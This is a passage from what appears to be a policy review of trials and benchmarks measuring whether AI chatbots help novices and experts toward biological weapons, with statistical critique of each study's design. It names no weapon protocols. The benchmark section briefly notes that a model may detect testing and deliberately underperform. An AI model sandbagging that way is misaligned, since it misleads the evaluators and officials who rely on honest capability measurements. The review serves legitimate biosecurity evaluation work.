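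Opinion at RAND has also changed. Nearly two years after the red-team study, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), which argues for the claim in its title. The argument rests partly on a historical case, so the paper is a reason to doubt that the old result still holds, but it does not replace that result with a new measurement.

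### Questions with answer keys

Plans are hard to grade fairly, so the Scale AI and SecureBio study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), mostly used questions with known answers. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked through eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those working with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers, as a real user might, while those working without it had only the web.

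The Belfer Center's figure that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate comes from this study. The figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of success rates. Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, and Zhang and colleagues report a rise from approximately 5% to over 17%. Accuracy with AI was therefore about three and a half times as high. Starting from 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of 12% to 27%.

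This is good evidence that AI helps beginners with hard questions, because even the bottom of that range is more than double the starting point. But the starting point was very low, and people with AI still got most answers wrong. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with AI, slightly above the 22.2% that experts scored without it.

One of the eight task sets, a long virology exercise, showed no gain from AI. The web-only group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference the researchers treat as negligible. They had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect that the exercise therefore tested reading rather than the ability to find the right source. If they are right, much of a chatbot's benefit to beginners comes from finding the right source quickly, and people who already have it gain much less. The evidence for this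 is thin, because the researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models refused some requests.

The study's other weaknesses mostly concern who took part. Ten people without a science background did the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. Alternating cancels out differences in ability, but it means many answers came from very few people. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Some participants in both groups had tested language models before, so they were beginners in biology but perhaps not in using AI, and an ordinary person might gain less. A few participants found some of the questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early on one task set.

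Scale AI and SecureBio ran the study with co-authors at Oxford and Berkeley, and the paper names no outside funder. Scale AI and SecureBio both test AI models for dangerous abilities, so they have an interest in the subject seeming important. Grading against answer keys limits how much that interest could affect the scores.

### A rule fixed before the results

RAND, Anthropic and Scale AI each had to decide how to interpret their results. Researchers who choose a standard after seeing the results can, even in good faith, pick one that suits them. Amazon's study set out to avoid this by fixing its criteria first. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Amazon's own responsible-AI team ran the trial on an unreleased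 model with the firm Nemesys Insights, whose staff are among the authors, and the paper names no outside funder.

The biology part had 139 people. Each had passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but had not finished a degree in the field, so the trial excluded complete beginners as well as experts. They formed three groups:

- 45 people wrote a plan on the first day with an ordinary search engine, then revised it on a second day with the model;
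- 45 people wrote a plan with the search engine and stopped there;
- 49 people wrote a plan with the model from the start.

This allowed two comparisons: new plans written with AI against the 90 written without it, and each revised plan against the same person's first attempt. Two technical experts and two security experts graded every plan, and Amazon brought in more when they disagreed sharply. The graders did not know which plans had involved AI, and staff removed remarks that would have revealed it.

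Amazon would declare material uplift only if at least one measure of plan quality met three conditions:

- the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures at once;
- the gain was at least 10% of the measure's scale, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100;
- both of these held for new plans and for revised ones.

The correction is needed because false positives become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one passes an uncorrected 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The size condition is needed because even a half-point gain could be statistically significant in a very large trial, and few officials would restrict a product over so small a gain.

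In biology no measure met all three conditions, so Amazon found no material uplift. In the same trial, Amazon also tested whether the model had taught at the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, with a threshold of 10% of cases. Graders gave this rating to 19% of the biology plans written or revised with AI, or about 18 of 94. The two criteria were both reasonable and chosen in advance, but they led to opposite conclusions from the same data.

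The expert-level criterion rates the model's instruction without a control group, while the uplift criterion compares what people produced with and without the model. An official who wants to know whether AI makes people more capable should give the uplift criterion more weight.

A model's ability to give expert-level instruction still has some value as an early warning. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so those novices were not getting everything the models could offer. If people become better at using AI, expert-level instruction that made little difference to their plans in 2026 might matter more later.

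Amazon's rule is strict, largely because it requires uplift in both new and revised plans. A model that greatly improved new plans but did nothing for existing ones would not meet the rule, although a person planning an attack needs only one of the two kinds of help. Gupta and colleagues found that the two can differ, and in at least one field they moved in opposite directions. A rule that accepted either would catch more real effects but also raise more false alarms. The model Amazon tested did meet the rule for radiological weapons, and Amazon then added safeguards and retested it before wider release.

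Smaller choices in the rule also matter, such as which experts' estimates to use. A separate criterion was how likely the plans were to cause mass casualties. For biology, the technical experts' average estimate was 2.6% and the security experts' was 19.6%. Amazon compared the lower figure with a 4% benchmark it had derived from 89 past plots, so the plans fell below the benchmark. The security experts' estimate would have put them well above it.

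The trial also had two design flaws. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the four extra hours. This would tend to exaggerate the help from AI, which makes the lack of material uplift in biology a little more convincing. The paper calls the study a randomised trial, but it describes an effort to balance the groups by previous experience with chatbots. That is weaker than random assignment, because the groups may differ in ways that nobody measured.

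### Why the results differ

| Trial | Run by | People in the biology comparison | AI they used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | RAND, with Gryphon Scientific | 12 teams of three | Two public chatbots, summer 2023 | 3.30 with AI, 3.52 without, on a 9-point scale; not significant |
| Anthropic | Anthropic; Deloitte graded | 8 to 10 per group | Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | 63% or 42% with AI, 25% without |
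| Zhang and colleagues | Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 | Several leading models, mid-2025 | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | Amazon and Nemesys Insights | 139 | One unreleased model | No material uplift |

Progress in AI explains only part of the pattern, because Amazon's trial is the most recent but found a smaller advantage over the internet-only group than Anthropic's or Scale AI's did. Amazon has not named the model it tested, which may have been weaker than the best available.

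Model refusals explain another part of the difference between the studies' results. RAND's teams struggled with refusals. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards from the model it tested. A trial without safeguards shows what a model could contribute if its safeguards failed or someone stole it. Officials need that result to decide whether the model requires safeguards at all. To judge whether existing safeguards work, they need a trial with safeguards on, which shows what a member of the public would get today.

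How much AI helps also depends on the task. A test question has one answer, which a chatbot may be able to supply, but a plan has many parts, and its author has to notice which of the model's suggestions are wrong. The same AI could therefore help a great deal with questions and very little with plans. Neither kind of trial involved laboratory work, where novices have so far gained little from AI.

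The same trial results can lead to different verdicts depending on how researchers score them. In Anthropic's trial, Sonnet 4 raised the average score by 17 points out of 100, more than the 10 points Amazon requires for a worrying effect. Anthropic instead divides the average score of the group using the model by that of the control group. That ratio was 1.70, well under Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8. With a control score of 25%, a model would have had to raise the average to 70% to reach that threshold, a gain of 45 points and more than four times what Amazon requires. Amazon also requires statistical significance, which groups of 8 to 10 might not have provided.

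Amazon's standard, a tenth of the scale, would be 0.8 points on RAND's scale of 1 to 9. RAND's study could detect only differences of about one point or more, so it might well have missed an effect that Amazon would call material.

Test results can also rank differently depending on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, AI multiplied scores on the Virology Capabilities Test by 5.4, a gain of about 23 points. On a similar test about human pathogens, it multiplied scores by only 4 but raised them by 31 points. A rule therefore has to specify the measure before anyone sees the data.

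A rule fixed in advance still leaves room for judgement. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 fell below the limit that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the danger, and it added safeguards. That was sensible with so few participants, but it means that Anthropic did not decide by the published number alone. The same discretion could let a developer pass a model that narrowly exceeds the limit, so officials relying on such a rule would want to know beforehand how the company will handle close results.

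### A baseline that keeps moving

Because Google shows AI-written summaries above search results, researchers in the Scale AI and SecureBio study required the control group to use the plain "Web" tab, which omits them. The researchers tracked use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out that someone had used a chatbot elsewhere.

Turning off AI summaries keeps the comparison clean but makes it artificial. An ordinary person who searches the web in late 2026 gets AI answers without asking for them. The control group searches the way people did a few years ago, so each year it represents less realistically what people can do without a particular model.

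Developers use different baselines. Anthropic said in 2025 that it measures success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet, according to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of company policies.

The choice of comparison group greatly affects how much difference a model appears to make. In Anthropic's trials, the group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and the group using Sonnet 3.7, a model already on sale, scored 1.53 times as high, which makes Opus 4's score about 1.65 times Sonnet 3.7's. Sonnet 4's score was 1.11 times Sonnet 3.7's. These ratios are rough because Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round, but they show how a baseline that includes existing AI makes each new model look like a small step. Many small steps could add up to a large change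 without any single model failing a test that uses such a baseline.

A fixed baseline avoids that problem, but once every leading model far exceeds what people could do in 2023, the comparison cannot show whether holding back another model would make any difference.

The right baseline therefore depends on the decision. Officials considering whether to delay a single model while its rivals stay on sale need to know how much risk it adds beyond what those rivals already pose. For measures that would apply whichever model people use, such as DNA synthesis screening, a comparison with having no chatbots at all is more useful because it shows how much AI as a whole has raised the danger. A trial could answer both questions with three groups: one using a plain search engine, one using AI that is already public and one using the new model. It would need 50% more people than a two-group trial of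 the same precision.

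## Is help with one step enough, or must evidence cover the whole path?

Most studies of AI biorisk test an information step, and even the laboratory trials cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. The largest of those trials, by Active Site, found no significant benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out that AI doubles a beginner's chance of success. Nobody can ethically test the whole path to a weapon, so officials have to decide how much weight to give evidence about parts of it.

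### What a benchmark score can establish

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the benchmarks closest to laboratory work. Its designer, SecureBio, often used images as well as text and tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the web. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on the test.

Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than two others that AI companies often report. Its virology questions are meant to test practical know-how, which researchers call tacit knowledge. One of the other tests resembles a science quiz. In part of the second, the model must find errors that were added to published laboratory instructions, although a real user could look up the correct version.

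Even so, Ho and Berg argue that a model with a low score probably adds little danger, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". Each question clearly describes a problem that an expert has already noticed. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice and describe the problem, judge whether the model's answer makes sense and then carry it out. Similarly, the model in Amazon's trial often taught at an expert level without materially improving people's plans.

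A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats most scores as lower bounds, because a determined user can give a model better tools and instructions than a standard test does. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Other scores are too high, for example when the answers leak into a model's training data. SecureBio has an interest in defending benchmarks because it makes them, but it is frank about their faults. It ranks them as evidence above purely theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials.

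Low scores are becoming rare anyway. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on troubleshooting questions. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, wrote in a post for the research organisation METR (2026) that companies used to cite below-expert scores to help rule out risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the scores can no longer help rule it out.

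Harder benchmarks restore some of the lost information. AISI found that models could look up the parts needed for one biological design task but struggled to combine them into a complete design, even though all the work was on a computer. The company Gamow Labs built 20 tasks from decisions real laboratories had faced. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) report in *LabBench* that the best AI agents met about 41% of the criteria for choosing the next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge. An expert might be able to supply such a hint, but a beginner probably could not.

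OpenAI has also moved towards testing longer stretches of work. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that one evaluation measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone in a simulation with harmless organisms. This covers more of the path than a quiz does, but a simulation leaves out human errors such as dropping a sample or misjudging what is under a microscope.

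### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what beginners can do in a real laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

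An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning their group.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They were told the goal of each task but given no instructions, and they could try as many times as they liked. The scientists who checked the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure as whether a person completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together these tasks stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus, using low-risk materials.

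Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers tested only whether AI improved success, so the p-value of 0.759 is the probability that the AI group would do at least this well if AI made no difference. As a rough check, the groups were almost the same size, so if AI made no difference, each of the nine finishers would be about equally likely to come from either group. Nine coin tosses give four or more heads about three times in four.

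The results for individual tasks look better for AI, as Active Site's own summary of the trial emphasises.

| Task | With AI | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The largest gap was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%. Its p-value of 0.059 just misses the usual 5% standard, and Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would have a p-value that low about 22% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% against 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. But excluding dropouts weakens the comparison, because the remaining groups are no longer exactly those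 formed by random assignment.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. The earlier figure of 0.79 is based on how many people completed all three core tasks, though its range happens to have the same upper limit of 2.62. The core-task result deserves more weight because the researchers planned that analysis in advance.

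They also followed people through the smaller steps within each task. At 21 of the 22 steps, or 16 of 17 by the count in Active Site's summary, more of the AI group succeeded. These counts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. Anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so a few able people can raise the figures for a whole series of steps. A model that allowed for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

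The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Both had a representative on the advisory board. The two would tend to have opposing interests, and Hong and colleagues report that neither had authority over the design.

### What the null result rules out

A null result means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. Officials need the range of differences that fit the data, because it shows how large a benefit could have gone undetected.

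The observed difference was 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points. Each rate is itself uncertain. Using a standard formula that works for small counts, the 95% range is 2.0% to 12.6% for the AI group and 2.8% to 14.5% for the web-only group. The greatest benefit from AI would come with a true AI rate near the top of its range and a true web-only rate near the bottom. Both are unlikely to happen at once, so statisticians square the two distances, add them and take the square root:

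- highest difference: −1.4 + √[(12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²] = −1.4 + 8.3 = +6.9 points;
- lowest difference: −1.4 − √[(5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²] = −1.4 − 8.5 = −9.9 points.

Out of every 100 beginners, then, AI might have prevented as many as ten from finishing or enabled as many as seven more to finish. A larger gain is hard to reconcile with the data. This is useful to know because specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that AI would raise completion from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points, and the researchers had planned for an increase of almost 22 points. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

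But seven extra finishers per 100 would roughly double the web-only rate of 6.6%. According to Hong and colleagues, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Officials therefore can't conclude from the trial that AI does not help novices in the laboratory, or cite the 1.42 as proof that it does.

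To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. If a trial that large produced the same success rates, the range would shrink to roughly −5 to +2 points, and officials could fairly dismiss a doubling. The original trial cost $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues suggest that longer trials or larger pilot studies could also help, because the main problem was that so few people in either group finished.

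The result applies to novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. In the same June 2025 article, Ho and Berg had warned that a laboratory trial could exaggerate the danger by providing a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it by giving people less time than a determined attacker would take. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through the whole process. Even the nine who finished had covered only part of one stage on the path to harm.

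### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five used an OpenAI model and the web, and five used the web alone. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about one time in four.

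Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then succeeded. The paper gives the final totals as four of five with AI and three of five without, but the attempts it describes add up to only two successes without AI. The scientists also helped people who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

The pilot is more informative about how AI fails. A version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later version, which replied in text, seemed to avoid that problem, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down. The Los Alamos scientists concluded that studies like theirs should focus on describing such difficulties because people and laboratories vary too much for formal statistical tests. That advice suits a study of ten people, but an official who wants to know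 whether AI raises the success rate still needs a study with enough people to measure it.

AISI has run its own laboratory studies but has published very little about them. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI doesn't report a success rate for a group without a model, so the first finding can't show whether the model helped. The second may only mean that keen participants asked more questions and would have done better anyway. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between use and success in cell culture and found none.

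AISI reported that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment compared with non-experts using the web (interval 2.8 to 7.9). It does not give the success rates behind that ratio, which could mean a rise from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%. Either would be a large gain, but AISI has not reported how many of the non-experts could have carried out their own plans.

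### Lack of skill or bad advice

The gap between what models know and what Active Site's beginners achieved has two main explanations. The beginners may have lacked hands-on skill, in which case better chatbots may not help much. Or the models may have given them poor advice, a problem that may already be disappearing.

Some of the evidence suggests that hands-on skill was an obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. People in the AI group found AI less helpful at the end of the trial than in the second week, while the web-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

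But the models also made mistakes that were unrelated to participants' hands-on skills. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains that molecular cloning begins with choices a person can make entirely on a computer, and that the models often got them wrong. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 made their final attempt with an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

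If all 60 had started with a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% rather than 16%. The 32% is probably too high, because those who chose well were likely to be more able in other ways too. Still, the gap suggests that bad advice accounted for a good part of the failure.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials might find more uplift. Their study is the closest published evidence to a laboratory test of 2026 models, but it measures the models' advice, not what beginners would have done with it. Righetti adds that users may improve too. In Active Site's AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be a natural way to ask what has gone wrong.

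### When help with one step matters

The blogger 1a3orn argued that a perfect tutor removes only the share of the difficulty that comes from missing knowledge. This is right for time or effort, which add up across steps. If planning takes a fifth of a project, a machine that plans instantly shortens the project by only a fifth. Something similar may be happening in ordinary science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

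The chance of success works differently, because a person has to pass every step, so the probabilities multiply. A password takes seconds to type, but someone who doesn't have it can't continue. Suppose a path has four steps, and a beginner's chances of passing each one after reaching it are 20%, 90%, 10% and 50%.

| Case | Chance at each step | Chance of completing the path |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20%, 90%, 10%, 50% | 0.9% |
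| AI triples the chance at the first step | 60%, 90%, 10%, 50% | 2.7% |
| AI makes the easy second step certain | 20%, 100%, 10%, 50% | 1.0% |
| AI raises each of the three harder steps by a quarter | 25%, 90%, 12.5%, 62.5% | 1.8% |
| AI triples the first, but the last is impossible | 60%, 90%, 10%, 0% | 0% |

Tripling the chance of success at one step triples the chance of completing the path, however hard the other steps are, unless one of them is impossible. But because the other steps are hard, this adds fewer than two successes for every 100 people who try. Help with a step that nearly everyone already passes makes almost no difference. Modest help at several steps can nearly double the overall chance, even though a trial that tested each step separately might find no significant effect. The small gains across Active Site's tasks are consistent with that pattern, but they could also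 be due to luck.

The multiplication can mislead because it assumes that the people who receive help at one step have the same chance as everyone else at the next. Imagine 100 people, of whom 30 have the knowledge for a task and 10 have the practical skill. If all 10 skilled people already have the knowledge, giving it to everyone more than triples the number who have it, but still only 10 can do the task. If only one of the skilled people had the knowledge to begin with, the same help would raise the number who can do the task from one to 10.

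An official who multiplied Active Site's published success rates would have underestimated how many participants could complete all three core tasks, because the same few able people tended to succeed at all of them. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at virus production had done both. In the web-only group, 12% succeeded at virus production and 18% at cloning. If those two successes had been unrelated, about 2% would have completed all three tasks (0.12 × 0.18 ≈ 0.02), but 6.6% did. In the group with AI, the same calculation gives 3%, but 5.2% completed all three.

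To judge whether help with one step is dangerous, officials need to know how many people now fail at that step and whether those people could complete the other steps. Benchmark scores measure neither. Active Site's trial provides partial evidence on both, but only for novices and part of the laboratory stage.

### The demand for evidence on the whole path

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for covering the whole path in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the evidence up to late 2024. They point out that information is usually needed early, and that no harm can follow until somebody makes a dangerous organism and releases it. They found no study connecting easier access to information with success at later steps. They quote Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and ask researchers to analyse the whole path, including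 materials, specialised skills and laboratories.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that chatbots gave no meaningful advantage over the web even for information and planning, but later trials by Anthropic and by Scale AI and SecureBio found large gains on written tasks. Their main point has held up better. Large gains on written tasks did not lead to large gains in Active Site's laboratory, much as they would have expected. Several of them worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in light regulation, but that doesn't affect whether a biological attack requires other steps. It is less clear that Sagan's rule applies, because the claim that a knowledgeable tutor might help a beginner in a laboratory is quite ordinary, even though the scale of the harm that could follow is extraordinary.

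The main objection to requiring evidence for the whole path is that nobody could ever supply it. A full test would require people to make and use a real weapon, which no ethics board would approve, so officials who insist on such a test will never accept that a model is dangerous. Anyone who wants to argue that the model is safe, however, needs to name only one untested step. That step was laboratory skill when researchers had tested only knowledge, and it can be materials or release now that they have tested some laboratory skills.

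This treats the unknown probability of one step as zero, which makes the probability of the whole chain zero. The real figure may be small, but somebody has to estimate it, and the final estimate should reflect the uncertainty. Even an actual attack might not settle the argument because, as SecureBio notes, investigators would still have to show that the attacker could not have carried it out without AI.

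This objection does not make evidence about one step sufficient, because some barriers may be strong enough to stop nearly everyone. It is sensible to ask for evidence that a particular barrier holds, and people who find that barrier reassuring should have to provide it too. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that laboratory inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so it is expert opinion rather than a measurement.

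Active Site's trial gives some support to each side. More than half of the web-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one in 15 of that group completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. Inexperience kept most beginners, though not all, from completing the three tasks, with or without AI.

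Peppin and colleagues ask for an analysis of the whole chain, which is easier to provide than a single test that covers it. Researchers can study the stages separately with harmless substitutes and then combine the results. The Los Alamos scientists recommend dividing a laboratory task into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one. Otherwise, the later segments would test only the few people who passed the earlier ones. For stages that nobody can test safely, analysts have to use expert estimates and say so.

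Developers already act on partial evidence. Anthropic judged in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons, but it added protections against them anyway. A developer could make such decisions more predictable by naming warning signs that a trial can measure, such as how much time AI saves beginners or how often an expert would have to correct them. If the developer set the levels that would trigger protections before seeing the results, a bad result would be harder to dismiss because the trial left something out.

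SecureBio hopes to make benchmarks more informative by tying them to laboratory trials. If transcripts show which wrong answers caused people to fail, testers can write questions about those points and ask each new model at little cost, without waiting for another trial. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is an early attempt at this, but it relies on one trial and covers only one task in detail. The next trial could test the reanalysis directly. If bad advice was the main obstacle in molecular cloning, beginners using 2026 models should do clearly better than the 16% who succeeded in 2025. If they don't, the case that practical skill is the real barrier will be much stronger.

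## Does it matter more that AI helps novices or experts?

Active Site's laboratory trial tested novices, and much of the public argument has been about them. Some biosecurity researchers think experts are more important to watch. A trained scientist can already do most of what a beginner finds impossible, so a model that supplies one missing piece of knowledge could make that scientist dangerous long before it makes a beginner competent. In written trials, AI has roughly doubled the scores of PhD-level biologists, though their plans still contained errors that would make the plans fail. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of experts in a real laboratory.

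### Why novices might matter more

There are far more novices than experts, so a small improvement among novices could add more capable people than a large one among experts. In a country with 100 novices for every expert, raising the novices' success rate by one percentage point would add as many capable people as raising the experts' rate from 0% to 100%. The same is true of people who want to cause harm, if they are as common among novices as among experts.

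A null result in novices is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a gain too small for the trial to detect could still account for most of the risk AI adds. Active Site's data were consistent with AI enabling up to seven more novices in every 100 to finish. At 100 novices per expert, that would mean up to seven more capable people for each expert in the country, which is more than any improvement among experts could add.

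*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. This is informed opinion rather than a measurement, and their view of the chief threat combines two different problems, because a state with a weak weapons programme can still employ trained biologists.

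The argument from numbers fails if novices still have no chance at some later step, because AI then adds no one to the number of people who can complete the whole path. It also assumes that every capable person is equally dangerous, although an expert could probably do more damage than a novice who had only just managed the work.

### Why experts might come first

A lack of hands-on skill stops many beginners, but experts have that skill and often a laboratory to use it in. They may lack knowledge of a neighbouring field, which is the kind of help a language model is best suited to provide.

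Two past cases offer some support for worrying about experts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had people with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, but their attempts failed and the cult killed people with a chemical weapon instead. US investigators concluded that a biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Aum is the more worrying example because its members had training and wanted mass casualties, but could not make their biological weapons work. Nobody can know whether a chatbot would have helped them succeed, and two cases are too few to show how often experts turn to violence.

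The argument is also about timing. A hypothetical task might require ten pieces of know-how, of which an expert has nine and a novice has one. If each year's models reliably supply one more, the expert can complete the task after one year and the novice after nine. An official who waits for novices to succeed in a trial would then learn of the danger eight years after experts became able to cause it. Real progress is less regular, but experts will tend to succeed first when both groups face the same task and the model helps them with the same things.

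When less-trained people and experts attempt different tasks, a model can become dangerous in the hands of the less-trained people first. Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical training who want to make a known type of weapon, and another for well-resourced teams developing a novel weapon. A model crosses the second if it can replace the world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the first threshold, as a precaution, but concludes that it has not reached the second.

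If experts with AI cannot complete a task in a trial, novices with the same AI almost certainly can't either, but experts might still succeed where novices fail. This reasoning doesn't apply to how much people improve. Experts who nearly always succeed without AI can gain only a little from it, and novices might still gain much more.

### Trials with trained people

OpenAI ran the first sizeable comparison of novices and experts in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some biology, and gave them written tasks about creating a biological threat. Some participants in each group had only the web, while others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and their completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

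None of these gains was statistically significant. The comparison between experts and students is even less certain, because the 0.63-point difference between their accuracy gains combines the uncertainty in both. The trial is therefore weak evidence that experts benefit more, and it tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Anthropic has since run a series of trials in which PhD-level biologists wrote a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the work. Anthropic reports that participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the score of a group with only the internet. That implies an internet-only score of about 0.34.

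| Model used | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

The trend is towards fewer errors, but the groups were small and the conditions changed. The later trials had only 10 to 12 people using each model, and the Mythos Preview trial had only six people using the internet alone. Opus 4.6 produced more failures than the older Opus 4.5, possibly because its users had one day less. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 also gives the Opus 4.5 score as 0.61 rather than 0.668, which would lower the ratio from 1.97 to about 1.8 if the internet-only score stayed the same.

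Anthropic also changed its definition of a worrying result. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it had registered two warning signs: a score more than twice that of the internet-only group, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The Opus 4.5 group narrowly avoided triggering the first, scoring 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group. It did not trigger the second either, averaging 5.8 failures by the figure Anthropic gave at the time. For the next model, the company lowered the failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 after consulting experts. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures, which would have triggered the old warning but did not trigger the new one.

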